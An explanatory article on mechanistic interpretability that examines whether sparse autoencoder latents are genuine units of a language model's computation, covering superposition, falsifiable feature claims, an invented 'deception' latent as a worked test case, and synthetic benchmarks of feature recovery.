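# When a learned internal feature counts as a real unit of a model's computation

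## What a candidate feature is and what it would mean for it to be real

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what happens inside it. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or a piece of one). Researchers can record every activation on any input, but they have no obvious way to divide an activation into meaningful parts. Since 2023, many of them have used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to do this. An SAE is a small second network that rewrites each activation as a short sum of directions from a large learned set. Researchers then give the directions labels, such as "legal terms", and often treat them as the parts the model computes with. Whether this is justified depends on what counts as a part, and researchers have not agreed on that.

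### From neurons to directions

Neurons, the individual numbers in the list, are the natural first guess for the parts, but many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties of the input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) opens by noting how convenient it would be if each neuron responded to just one, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and another in a well-known vision model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

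*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review by Bereska and Gavves (2024), lists several possible reasons why a single neuron responds to unrelated things. A feature here is a property that the model represents, and a direction is a fixed pattern across all the neuron activations in a layer. The network may lay its features along directions that don't line up with single neurons. Noise during training may also push it to spread one feature over several neurons. The explanation that motivates sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by storing them as overlapping directions.

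A space with *n* dimensions holds only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions at *almost* right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Features stored along these directions interfere, meaning that activating one changes the readings of others. For example, we can store five features in two dimensions as arrows of length 1 spaced 72 degrees apart, and read each feature by measuring how far the activation extends along its arrow. When only feature A is active, at strength 1, the reading along A is 1, the readings along its two neighbours are 0.31, and those along the far two are −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only A. But if A and C, which is two places round the circle, are both active at strength 1, their arrows largely cancel, and the same steps leave a positive reading only for B, the inactive feature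 between them.

So the scheme works as long as few features are active at once. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data with such sparse features. The networks represented more features than a linear scheme could, but the features interfered with one another, and a nonlinear step had to filter out the interference.

Superposition presupposes something about format, namely that features are directions in the first place. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write it as

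$$f(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + z_M(x)\,a_M$$

where *f(x)* is the model's representation of the input *x*, each *a* is a direction, and each *z* is the strength of one feature on that input. For a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon, the strengths for "tennis", "Novak Djokovic", "an event in England" and "a decisive victory" would all be above zero, and nearly all the others would be zero. They add two requirements. At most *K* features are active on any input, and the strengths must be recoverable from *f(x)* alone. The second leans on the first: since *M* is far larger than the number of dimensions, many different sums produce the same activation, and sparsity is what narrows them down.

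### The sparse autoencoder

If activations really are sparse sums of unknown directions, one can try to find the directions by looking for any set that rebuilds the activations sparsely. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, did this on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models. In its general form an SAE has two steps:

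$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,x + b_E) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_D\,c + b_D$$

*x* is now the activation itself. The encoder, on the left, turns it into a longer list *c*, whose entries are called latents. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so each latent is either off or on with a positive strength. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each latent's strength by its direction (a column of *W<sub>D</sub>*) and adds up the results to get the reconstruction *x̂*. Together, the columns form the dictionary. Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler version in which the decoder is the transpose of the encoder's matrix, while *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the form in which it need not be. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* describes splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents. Anthropic calls these latents "features" and "units", which assumes much of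 what is in question.

Training adjusts the matrices to make this quantity small:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. Without it, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the encoder could produce sparse codes that preserve nothing about the activation. The right-hand term is the sum of all the latents' strengths multiplied by a constant λ, which sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. This penalty discourages the SAE from rebuilding every activation out of many small contributions. Cunningham and colleagues also fix each direction at length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

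Neither term measures what happens in the layers after the activation. The SAE receives the list of numbers but no information about how the model uses them.

### What the penalty rewards

Two dictionaries can each rebuild the activation (1, 1) exactly. The first has a horizontal direction (1, 0) and a vertical direction (0, 1), each used at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2 (leaving λ aside). The second has a single diagonal direction of length 1, (0.71, 0.71), used at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41. Both have zero reconstruction error, so the diagonal is favoured because its penalty is lower.

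Which directions the model uses depends on the next layer. If one part of that layer reads only the first number and another part reads only the second, the model uses the horizontal and the vertical. If the layer reads only the sum of the two, the model uses the diagonal. The SAE's training loss is the same in both cases, so it learns the diagonal whether or not the model uses it.

An SAE doesn't always learn the diagonal. If some inputs produce (1, 0) and others (0, 1), a dictionary with only two latents does better with the horizontal and the vertical. The diagonal and the horizontal can't rebuild (0, 1) because strengths can't be negative, and the nearest they get is (0.5, 0.5). With three latents, the SAE can keep all three directions and use the diagonal whenever both numbers are present. What it learns therefore depends on how often features occur together in the data and on the size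 of the dictionary. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that when two features *always* occur together, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the research organisation Apollo Research, gives a more concrete version. Suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents will learn one latent per combination, because each object then activates only one latent, whereas separate latents for colour and shape would require two. Adjusting the sparsity penalty probably won't help, since the combinations are the sparser description at any setting.

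### Three claims inside one word

Calling a latent a feature can mean any of three things. The first is *presence*, meaning that a suitable method can recover the information from the activation. The second is *influence*, meaning that changing the activation along the latent's direction changes the model's output. The third is *use*, meaning that the model's later steps compute with that direction in ordinary operation, and only this makes the latent a unit of computation.

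It is easier to show that a feature is present in a model's activations than to show that the model uses it. Researchers usually collect the passages on which a latent is most active and write a label that summarizes them. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) objects that even an accurate label doesn't establish what changes in the model's computation when the latent switches on or off. A feature can also be present without the model using it at all. The Apollo post imagines a layer of ten neurons that serves only to approximate the square of a number. The next set of weights reads one direction in that ten-dimensional space, and the nine directions orthogonal to it have no effect. An SAE trained on the ten activations will return a set of directions, but quite likely none of them will be the one the weights read.

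Showing that a latent influences the model's output takes an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that is active on apostrophes and subtracted its contribution from the activation. The prediction that fell most was the letter "s", as expected if the model uses the latent to complete words like "let's". This is much better evidence than a list of apostrophes on which the latent is active. It still isn't quite evidence that the model normally uses the latent, because an intervention can put the model into a state that no ordinary input produces, and the output may then change by a route the model doesn't normally take. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that researchers can replace part of an activation, get exactly the change in behaviour they predicted, and still be wrong about the mechanism.

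### A description of the data or of the model

A well-known illustration of the difference between a feature being present in a model and the model using it comes from an online forum thread about SAEs. A commenter asked readers to imagine a network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers process the language and reduce the request to fifty variables, such as furriness, size and tail length. The remaining thirty layers do only geometry, using those fifty values to work out which shapes to draw.

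Suppose someone who doesn't know how the network works trains an SAE on its second half, using many requests for many animals. The commenter guesses that the latents will be "giraffe" and "elephant", with "fat giraffe" appearing in a larger dictionary. No step in the second half operates on "giraffe", but because these latents are easy to label, they could lead someone to conclude that the network holds a big compressed library of animals. Such a library could not draw a unicorn if there were none in the training data, but the network can when its fifty variables are set by hand to suitable values. On this view, the SAE has shown that the activations can be written as a sparse sum, which may only reflect the requests for animals and not the algorithm.

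The "giraffe" latent would probably pass a test of influence, too. Its direction is a mixture of the fifty variables, so amplifying it should make the drawing more giraffe-like. A researcher who did this and saw a longer neck could easily make the mistake of reporting that the latent was the network's giraffe unit.

The example reflects a general argument about which variables are useful. Temperature and volume are useful for describing a gas because every gas always has both, and their values can occur in any combination. Such variables are the opposite of sparse. If a model summarizes its inputs with variables like these, a method that looks for sparse descriptions will tend to miss them and return the inputs they summarize.

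A reply in the same thread accepted the animal case but denied that language models resemble it. The drawing network does the same thing on every input, while a language model can do an enormous number of things and does roughly one at a time. A single code with a coordinate for every variable in every task would be vast, and mostly wasted on impossible states, such as one that specifies the height of an animal, the mood of a Latin verb and a position in a piece of Rust code. So the model reuses the same dimensions for different tasks. In that case the variables are sparse even if each task has a dense code of its own, because most tasks are idle. The SAE's limited dictionary size then helps, because with thousands of other tasks to cover, the SAE may not have room for a thousand animal latents and may learn the fifty variables instead.

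This reply seems right about language models, and it answers the objection that sparsity is simply the wrong thing to look for. It gives less reason to trust any given latent, because the sparsity penalty favours "giraffe" while scarce space favours "furriness", and the reply doesn't settle which pressure is stronger for a particular task. By the same reasoning, a larger dictionary makes space less scarce and so weakens the helpful pressure towards "furriness".

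The Apollo post names the two possibilities. *Features of the activations* are whatever best describes the statistics of the activations, for instance the set of parts that lets someone record them in the fewest bits. *Features of the model* are the parts that make a diagram of the model's own causes and effects as simple as possible. The two may coincide, and in the comments under the post a defender of the argument agreed that it was not conclusive. The argument does establish that activations alone aren't enough to determine whether the two coincide.

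### How much the hypothesis has to cover

Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separates a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis from a strong one. The weak version is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions in its activations. The strong version is that all or the vast majority are. Smith, who was working on SAEs at Google DeepMind when he wrote the essay, considers the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative. Finding many features that are directions doesn't rule out features that aren't.

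He then identifies a further assumption, often left unstated, that each direction stands for one thing a person could understand in isolation. This monosemanticity assumption could fail even if the strong version held. A loop counter, for example, does a definite job in a program, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, and nobody could understand it without knowing the program. A model might well devote directions to such things, and a label based on the text that activates one of them would be very unlikely to capture what it does.

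Smith calls the combination of the strong version and the monosemanticity assumption the strong feature hypothesis. If it is true, a long enough catalogue of labelled features is a complete description of the model. This matters for AI safety because one proposed approach is to list every feature and check whether each is safe.

Smith gives several reasons for doubt. A larger dictionary isn't necessarily better. A model that represents three colours and three shapes has six features, but an oversized dictionary can memorise the nine combinations instead, and in the limit could hold one direction for each data point. He also borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A chess player might look up an inner statement of how knights move, or might have only habits that produce legal knight moves, with the rule stored nowhere. If models hold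 some knowledge tacitly, no dictionary of directions will list it. Even an explicit feature may explain less than it seems to. If we are told that a model recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature", we learn something about the format of the representation but little about how the recognition works.

Most of these are possibilities rather than findings, so they weaken the case for the strong hypothesis without refuting it. Direct evidence against it would be a mechanism that a model clearly uses and that can't be broken into single directions. Researchers have reported features that need more than one dimension, though a defender can always loosen the definition of "feature" to include them. None of this matters much for individual latents, because a particular latent can be a unit of computation in a model where the strong hypothesis is false. But in such a model, we couldn't infer that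 a complete catalogue of features fully explains the computation.

### What "real" could mean

Cunningham and colleagues take a broadly realist view of features. They suppose that a network has "unknown, ground truth network features" and that the SAE's task is to learn a direction close to each of them. On this reading, a latent is right or wrong depending on how well it matches one of these features, whether or not anyone finds it helpful. Bereska and Gavves hold a similar view. They define features as the units of a network's representations that can't be broken down further, and add that these needn't match any human concept.

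Peng and colleagues have developed the realist case furthest. They prove that, under certain conditions on the data and the directions, the sparse decomposition of a representation is unique among efficient ones, so they call its elements atomic. They illustrate the idea with vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might save effort by coining the word "sidewalktree", but once they also had to describe a tree standing alone, separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would be more efficient. "Sidewalktree" corresponds to the diagonal in the worked example, and they argue that sufficiently varied inputs eliminate it.

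They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that atomic features exist, and that one could take so strong a conclusion as a reason to doubt the premise. The theory assumes sparsity, so it would not apply to the drawing network, whose fifty variables are always on. The definition also requires that a feature be recoverable from the representation but places no requirement on later steps. Even if the theory is entirely correct, it could establish that each atom is present and unique without showing that the model uses it.

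An instrumental reading judges a latent by whether it helps someone do something, and sets aside the question of fit. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) names one such use in its title. For example, a latent might draw a researcher's attention to a pattern in ten thousand documents that nobody had thought to look for. The researcher can check the pattern in the documents themselves, so the latent is useful even if the model never reads that direction. But such a latent gives the researcher no grounds for saying why the model did what it did.

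An intermediate view, which also draws on Dennett, treats features as useful patterns. You can predict a pocket calculator's output very well by assuming that it follows the rules of arithmetic, even if nothing in its circuitry looks like those rules. The pattern is objectively real in that anyone who ignores it predicts worse, but it needn't be a component of the calculator. More than one pattern can exist at once, at different levels of detail. For roughly this reason, some people in the forum discussions weren't worried that an SAE's dictionary might divide things up differently from the model, since the dictionary may just be another legitimate level of description.

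How to judge the "giraffe" latent depends on the reading. A realist about the model's computation has to call it a mistake, since nothing downstream uses it. Someone who only wants to know which animal is about to appear can accept it. On the pattern view, it is a real but somewhat shallow pattern, because it works for every animal in the training data but not for the unicorn.

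## Stating the claim so that it can fail

Researchers usually support a latent's label by showing the passages on which the latent is most active. This evidence can't count against the label, because the label was written to summarise those same passages.

Choosing which latents to report makes this worse. A dictionary may hold 16,384 latents, and people naturally write about the ones whose top passages have an obvious theme. With that many latents, some will probably have top passages that share a theme, whether or not the latents track it.

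In *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), the author ran 85 philosophical prompts through a model and picked two of 16,384 latents for each class of prompt, such as contradictions. A figure shows that each latent is most active on its own class, but this result was guaranteed because the author had chosen the latents using the same 85 prompts. The author therefore calls them "correlational candidates, not established semantic detectors".

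Testing a label on new inputs can show that it fits only the passages it came from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes neuron 221 in BERT, an early language model. On one dataset, the sentences that activated the neuron most strongly suggested that it encoded something about song titles. When the same model was run on 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, the top sentences had nothing to do with song titles, and the top sentences from a collection of books suggested yet another meaning. Each label would have seemed right if checked only against the dataset it came from. Neuron 221 is not a latent, but latents are labelled by the same procedure.

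*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) attributes such illusions partly to looking only at highly activating inputs. This measures recall, here the share of those inputs that fit the label. A label as broad as "English text" could score perfectly. Showing that it is too broad requires looking at English text on which the neuron is inactive.

None of this makes top passages useless. They are a good source of hypotheses, but the test has to come from somewhere else.

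### What the claim has to contain

The claim "This latent represents deception" is hard to refute because it specifies so little. If the latent is inactive on a lie, a defender can reply that it tracks a different kind of lie. If steering has no effect, the defender can say that the strength may have been wrong. To make the claim testable, researchers need to name the layer, the range of inputs, the effect they expect from an intervention, at least one rival explanation, and a result that would make them abandon the claim.

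*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of interpretability producing findings that people can act on. A concept bottleneck model, which predicts using concepts that experts specify, did significantly better at assessing knee osteoarthritis from X-rays after experts corrected it. Sieve, a set of SAEs trained on code, improved a model's results on programming examples involving regular expressions (patterns for searching text). Only Sieve involves discovered latents. Nobody had to guess what the bottleneck model's concepts meant, because experts had defined them beforehand.

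Lee and colleagues complain that many other proposed features are non-specific, meaning that intervening on one changes several behaviours and leaves its role unclear. They add that several features can appear to influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which, if any, is the cause, and that the same intervention often has different effects on similar inputs. A claim can guard against non-specificity by listing what should not change as well as what should.

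A harder problem is that several explanations can fit the same behaviour. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on text in which all the doctors are men and no other men appear. One neuron makes the model choose the Spanish masculine "el". The neuron might track doctors, in which case the model is biased, or it might track men, in which case it isn't. Researchers can't tell which is true using sentences from the training text. They could find out with a sentence about a male nurse, but they will only think to try one after writing down both explanations.

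The claim also needs to state the expected effect across a range of steering strengths. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) examined a latent in a small Qwen model. The passages that activated it most strongly were disclaimers about being an AI, which suggests that amplifying it should produce more disclaimers. Without steering, the model gave disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity, so there was little room for a rise, but at the strongest amplification it gave none. At half that strength, it answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead of giving the disclaimer, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. A Gemma model showed a comparable but cleaner switch. A researcher who tested only one moderate strength, as is common, could have missed these effects.

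Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that papers should also state the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claim. None of the ten interpretability papers they examined had a section devoted to these assumptions. Papers often supported a causal claim with a validation score, such as the effect of an ablation, without explaining why the score would establish the claim. The ten papers were not a random sample, but two human coders found a similar pattern in a further check of thirty papers. Lin and Liu want authors to stress-test at least one assumption and explain how their conclusions would change if it failed.

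### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose that an explanation counts as mechanistic only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A *model-level* explanation covers the neural network but not the system around it, which may include prompts, tools and a method for sampling words. If a chatbot misinforms someone because its search tool returned a false page, no latent can fully explain the error, because part of the cause lies outside the network.

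An *ontic* explanation refers to real entities inside the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this with epistemic explanations, which may use convenient fictions to make something predictable. The instrumental reading of features is therefore not ontic, however useful the latents are.

A *causal-mechanistic* explanation traces every step of the process from cause to outcome. A correlation isn't enough, since ice cream sales rise with shark attacks as well as with temperature. It also isn't enough to state a purpose, such as that the heart is for pumping blood, or to appeal to a general law.

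*Falsifiable* means that the explanation yields predictions that could turn out wrong.

A label on one latent can't meet all of these conditions alone, because it covers at most one link in a causal chain. It is better to treat "this is the deception latent" as a claim about one part of a fuller explanation. Matching the model's outputs isn't enough to meet the conditions either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps also match. A claim that the model *uses* a latent is about those intermediate steps.

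Falsifiability is a fairly weak demand if researchers can repair a claim after every failure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, therefore also ask for explanations that are hard to vary, an idea they take from the physicist David Deutsch. They score an explanation *E* as

$$hv(E) = \log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where Acc(*E*) is the probability of the observed data if *E* is true, and *k*(*E*) measures how complex *E* is. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises its score. Suppose "deception" becomes "deception, and also short stories", and then "deception, and also short stories and honest mistakes". Each addition improves the fit but makes the explanation more complex. If "any invented or false statement" fits the same data without a list of additions, it should win.

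### Severe tests

A claim can be falsifiable and still face only tests that it would pass even if it were false. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) recommend severe tests, a notion from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A false claim would very probably fail a severe test. They suggest that researchers ask how likely their method would be to reveal that a mechanism is absent.

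In terms of probability, what matters is the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

Top passages pass almost every time whether the label is right or wrong, so the ratio of the two pass rates is close to 1 and passing is almost no evidence for the label. Vilas and colleagues add that the predictions should at least differ from those for an untrained model and from those of any plausible rival mechanism.

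*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind. Earlier researchers had identified "reasoning" latents by comparing activity on worked reasoning with activity on other text. The rival explanation was that these latents respond to words such as "wait" or "therefore". Ma and colleagues therefore set three criteria for a genuine reasoning latent: it should be much more active on reasoning than elsewhere, it should ignore ordinary text that merely contains words common in reasoning, and it should stay active on paraphrases of the reasoning.

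They took the top 100 candidate latents in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of the words on which each latent was most active into ordinary web text. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the candidates became more active by at least 0.2 standard deviations, the threshold for a small effect. In the 14 combinations tabulated in the main text, 23% to 66% showed a large effect, defined as at least 0.8 standard deviations.

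A language model then searched for counterexamples to 248 candidate reasoning latents that had passed the earlier screening. A counterexample was either a passage without reasoning that activated the latent above half its maximum on the original reasoning text, or a paraphrase of real reasoning on which its activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning latent.

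This is strong evidence against the claim that any of these latents tracks only reasoning, but weaker evidence against looser claims, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a latent with a real but imperfect connection to reasoning might well fail too. Ma and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out latents that mix verbal cues with some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning spread over many latents.

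### Fixing the threshold before the analysis

Ma and colleagues attached numbers to their criteria. Without numbers, researchers could decide what "much less active" means after seeing the results. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, proposes that researchers fix numerical thresholds, which he calls bars, before the analysis. He tried this on a tiny transformer with about 104,000 parameters that tracks nested brackets, a task simple enough for him to assign a role to every part of the model.

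| What McCann compared | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities of the explanation and the model (KL divergence, which is 0 when they match) | below 0.0001 | 0.000174 |
| Weights of the explanation and the model (mean squared error) | below 0.001 | 0 |
| Predicted and measured effects of replacing one component's activity (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9996 |
| Predicted and measured losses from ablating one component (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9997 |

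The explanation missed the threshold for outputs by a factor of 1.74. McCann reports this as a near miss and traces most of it to the part of the model that counts how deeply the brackets are nested. To check that the measure could detect a bad match, he damaged the model's depth output, and the divergence rose almost a thousandfold.

McCann mainly argues that when a claim misses a threshold fixed in advance, it has failed in a particular way, and researchers can't quietly replace it with a weaker claim. He credits the thresholds with three of the project's most useful results, because they made failures "sharp instead of negotiable". One was that a popular shortcut for predicting the effect of an intervention works badly on fully trained models.

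The same discovery shows that a fixed threshold isn't enough. Across five training runs, the correlation between the shortcut's predictions and the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, far below 0.99. McCann then switched to a method whose predictions must mathematically equal the measured effects, apart from rounding, so the model was certain to pass. The comparison of weights was also certain to pass, because he had built the explanation from the model's own weights. He is open about all this and treats only the comparison of outputs as a real test of the original model. The explanation failed when he used it to predict component effects in other training runs, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.69. Researchers should therefore fix the measurement as well as the threshold in advance, and check beforehand that the test can fail.

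Other studies have committed to more in advance. For *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of how analytic choices affect explanations of GPT-2 small, the researchers drafted two abstracts before the main run, one for each possible outcome. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) reports on a geometric property of SAE directions in a Gemma model. It judged each prediction only by where a confidence interval fell relative to a threshold set in advance. The result was the reverse of the prediction, and readers have less reason to suspect that the analysis was adjusted to produce it.

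### An invented example: the "deception" latent

Suppose that researchers train an SAE on the middle layer of a chat model. The dictionary has 16,384 latents, and the top passages for one of them are full of con artists, cover stories and lies to the police. Someone labels it "deception". The model, the latent and the passages are all invented, but the label is the sort that people concerned with AI safety would like to rely on. A full claim might read:

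> In English conversations, the latent in this model's middle layer is active when a speaker tries to make someone believe something the speaker thinks is false. Later layers use the latent when the model produces its own deceptive replies.

The rival to the deception explanation is that the latent represents any invented or false statement, whatever the speaker's intention. *Case Study*, part of an online checklist for judging interpretability claims, suggests comparing deception with similar cases, such as fiction and sarcasm. The useful cases here are inputs for which the two explanations make different predictions.

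| Input | If the label is "deception" | If it is "any invented or false statement" |
|---|---|---|
| A lie told to mislead | active | active |
| A true statement chosen to mislead | active | inactive |
| A short story | inactive | active |
| An honest mistake | inactive | active |
| A sincere, accurate answer | inactive | inactive |

The top passages all belong in the row for lies, where both explanations predict the same thing, so more of them wouldn't help us choose between the two. If the latent is as active on stories and honest mistakes as on lies, but inactive on misleading truths, the "deception" label is wrong.

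The claim also predicts that if the researchers retrain the SAE from different random starting values, the new dictionary will contain a latent with nearly the same direction that is active on the same passages. The prediction fails if the closest latent is no closer to the original than the best match among 16,384 random directions, which will itself be closer than a typical random direction. Failure wouldn't prove that the model ignores the original direction, but it would suggest that the latent depends a good deal on the particular training run.

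If the latent has the claimed causal role, ablating it should make the model deceive less in situations where it normally would, while leaving its stories and honest answers about as good as before. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, hold that a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it. So an interchange intervention, in which the researchers give the latent the value it takes on a lie while the model reads a sincere speaker, should make the model treat the speaker as deceptive. The claim fails if a random direction of the same size has as large an effect, or if ablation harms stories as much as lies, as we would expect under the rival explanation.

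The researchers should also agree in advance what they will conclude from a mixed result. For example, they might find that the latent reappears and the model uses it, but that it is active on every story. They would then have to drop the label "deception" and test the rival explanation on passages that weren't used to come up with it. If someone kept the old label and used the latent to detect lying, they would flag every story and miss true statements meant to mislead.

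## Testing the method against random controls and known answers

Testing a single latent makes sense only if SAEs can find a model's features, which researchers can check first. One way is to train SAEs on artificial activations built from features the researchers chose, then compare the resulting dictionary with those features. The true features of a real language model are unknown, so researchers instead compare the trained SAE with a control that had little chance to learn anything, such as a dictionary of random directions. If the control scores about as well as the SAE, the score is poor evidence that the SAE found the model's features.

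### Artificial activations with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) against both random controls and known answers in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. For the known answers, they made artificial data that fit the theory behind SAEs exactly. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents, of which about 20 could be active at once, to match the number of directions in the data and the number in each activation.

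The comparison covered four kinds of SAE, which differ mainly in how they keep the number of active latents low. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents on every input, here 20. BatchTopK keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch of inputs, so one input may use 30 and another 10. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE is trained as a set of nested dictionaries, so its first few latents must give a usable reconstruction on their own.

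To measure recovery, Korznikov and colleagues found the latent with the highest cosine similarity to each true direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three kinds recovered almost none. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a latent with a cosine above 0.8. Yet all three reached an explained variance of about 0.67, meaning that their reconstructions captured 67% of the variation in the activations, so anyone who looked only at reconstruction would have thought they worked reasonably well.

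TopK's success shows that the activations contained enough information to find the true features, so the other three methods failed because of how they learn. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

In real text some features are far more common than others, so in a second version of the data their frequencies ranged from about once in 16 activations to about three times in a million. All four kinds of SAE now had an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

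The frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose help explain this. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%, so an SAE can barely reduce its reconstruction error by learning the rest. An SAE that misses those features may be acceptable for summarizing typical activations, but it is unsuitable for finding a rare feature, such as one that responds to a particular toxin.

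One objection to this test is that its features are independent, whereas real ones often occur together. Korznikov and colleagues reply that correlations would only make the task harder. But the test may already be too hard. Two random directions in *n* dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√*n*, so with *n* = 100 and 20 features active at strengths near 1, the interference on any one reading is about √(20/100), or 0.45, which is nearly half the strength of an active feature.

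### Features that occur together

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built artificial data with milder interference and more realistic structure. Their standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once, so the same rough calculation gives an interference of about 0.21. Two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies. In their example, "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is, and "dog" only when "animal" is, while "dog" and "bird" can't be active together. They also added weak correlations across the whole set. Their SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because they assume that a real language model always has more features than an SAE has latents.

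Each latent was scored as a detector for the true feature it matched best. Precision is the share of the latent's active inputs on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent is active. The F1 score combines the two, and a perfect score is 1. Matryoshka SAEs did best, peaking at about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs missed.

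Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the linear representation hypothesis. This follows for their data, where the hypothesis is true by construction, but not for a language model, where the SAEs could be flawed and the hypothesis also false.

Reconstruction was again a poor guide to feature recovery. A matching pursuit SAE picks its latents one at a time, subtracting the part of the activation that each one explains before picking the next. These SAEs had the best reconstruction in the comparison but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, reconstruction improved further and recovery got worse, probably because these SAEs used accidental overlaps between directions.

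Stronger correlations between features also raised explained variance while slightly lowering F1. We would expect this if SAEs merge features that often occur together, as in the earlier diagonal-direction example.

The two teams disagree about which SAEs are best. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four kinds on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka SAEs had the *worst* recovery. Their average best cosine was 0.31 at 20 active latents, compared with 0.64 for TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't include plain TopK, and the teams scored recovery differently. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over the true features, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso averaged over matched pairs, which leaves out any feature the dictionary had no room for. Training settings may matter too. It's too early to choose an SAE on this evidence, but both teams found that an SAE can reconstruct well and still recover features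 poorly.

### When the sparsity setting is wrong

Researchers know how many features are active on a typical input when they use artificial data, but they have to guess for a language model, and a wrong guess can change what the SAE learns.

Suppose "animal" is the direction (1, 0) and "dog" is (0, 1), and "dog" is active only when "animal" is. Dogs then produce the activation (1, 1) and all other animals produce (1, 0). An SAE that has two latents but may use only one per input can reconstruct both activations perfectly with the directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). The latent for dogs has a cosine of only 0.71 with the true "dog" direction. The latent that matches "animal" is off for every dog, so its recall is poor even though its direction is correct.

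Allowing two active latents makes the correct dictionary possible, since "animal" and "dog" can now be active together. But the incorrect dictionary still reconstructs everything perfectly, and the penalty on total strength is lower for it, as it was for the diagonal.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with between 15 and 45 active latents on data with a true average of 34 active features. As the number of active latents rose, the latents missed fewer occurrences of their features (higher recall) but were more often active when the features were absent (lower precision), and no setting avoided both problems.

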